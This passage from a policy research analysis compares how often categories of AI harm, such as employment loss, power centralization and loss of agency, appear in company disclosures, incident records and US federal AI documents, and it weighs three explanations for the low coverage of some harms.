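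| Kind of harm | Never mentioned in filings |
|---|---|
| System failures | 33% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 30–42% |
| Employment harm | 55–64% |
| Power centralization | 95% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 97% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 100% |

Large companies that disclose a lot don't explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the subdomains among each company's incidents within a year. After the swap, companies would have disclosed 29% of the last three kinds of harm in advance, compared with the 1% they actually disclosed.

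The most likely explanation is that some harms cost companies more than others. A crash or a faulty product leads to recalls and lawsuits, but when the public no longer agrees on facts, no particular person can sue. Allmendinger and colleagues favour this explanation but cannot confirm it, because their data covered what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

The devaluation of human effort is one of the rarest risks in the federal documents but one of the better disclosed in company filings. Companies probably disclose it because artists and publishers can sue AI companies over copyright. The category is the same in both sets of documents, so its name and definition can't be the reason for the difference.

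### Does the mitigation database have the same gap?

MIT also maintains a database of 831 measures for reducing AI risks, drawn from 13 documents. The database sorts these measures by type of control, so readers can't use it to tell whether measures against job loss or lost agency are missing. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists the four main categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. Michaels and colleagues are still exploring how to link these to the risk categories.

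Researchers could code all 831 measures by subdomain, but the rule of one subdomain per item would work badly. Requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions, for example, might reduce discrimination, errors and loss of agency at once. A low count for employment would also be hard to interpret, because AI developers do not provide much of what helps people who lose their jobs, such as unemployment benefits.

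### Three readings of low coverage

The low counts in the federal documents have at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Lawmakers may be neglecting the harm. The Delphi survey's relatively high rating for inequality and unemployment gives this reading some support, but the archive excludes so much law that a document count can't establish neglect.

**General law already covers the harm.** This explanation fits the three economic subdomains well. Competition law applies to concentrated power, labour law to dismissals and copyright law to artists' work, whether or not AI is involved. No equally obvious body of law covers loss of agency. But existing law doesn't always stop lawmakers from writing about AI. The United States has long had general laws against discrimination, yet 87 of the 684 documents mention unfair discrimination by AI, more than twice as many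 as mention employment harm.

**Some categories may be too vague to match to documents.** Loss of agency is a plausible example, because its definition ranges from delegated decisions to unfulfilling lives. Employment harm is a less plausible one, because its definition mentions automating jobs. Vagueness can also raise a count, as it seems to have done for governance failure. The test on six documents provides little evidence either way. If those six had been drawn at random from documents like the federal ones, there would be a 55% chance that none mentioned loss of agency and a 72% chance that none mentioned employment harm.

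Different evidence would support each reading:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Neglect | People harmed in this way seek help under existing law and fail |
| General law | Courts and agencies already resolve such cases under labour, consumer or competition law |
| Vague category | People find the harm in documents that the model scored 1, or disagree with each other about whether it is there |

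The last of these three interpretations would be the easiest to check. The model found no mention of lost agency in 620 of the federal documents. If people read a random 100 of those and found it in five, then about 31 of the 620 probably mention it, and the total count would rise from 64 to about 95. Testing the other two interpretations would mean studying laws outside AGORA and what happens to people who rely on them.

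So far, researchers have found only a correlation between a harm's category and how often it appears in laws and incident records. MIT's categories can't have influenced most of these laws, because the repository came out in August 2024 and the documents go back to 2020. The categories can affect only how researchers count those laws. An official taxonomy might influence laws more. China's framework gained an entry on falling demand for labour in September 2025, so researchers could check whether Chinese rules on AI and employment became more common afterwards. Even if they did, worry about jobs might have led to both the entry and the rules.
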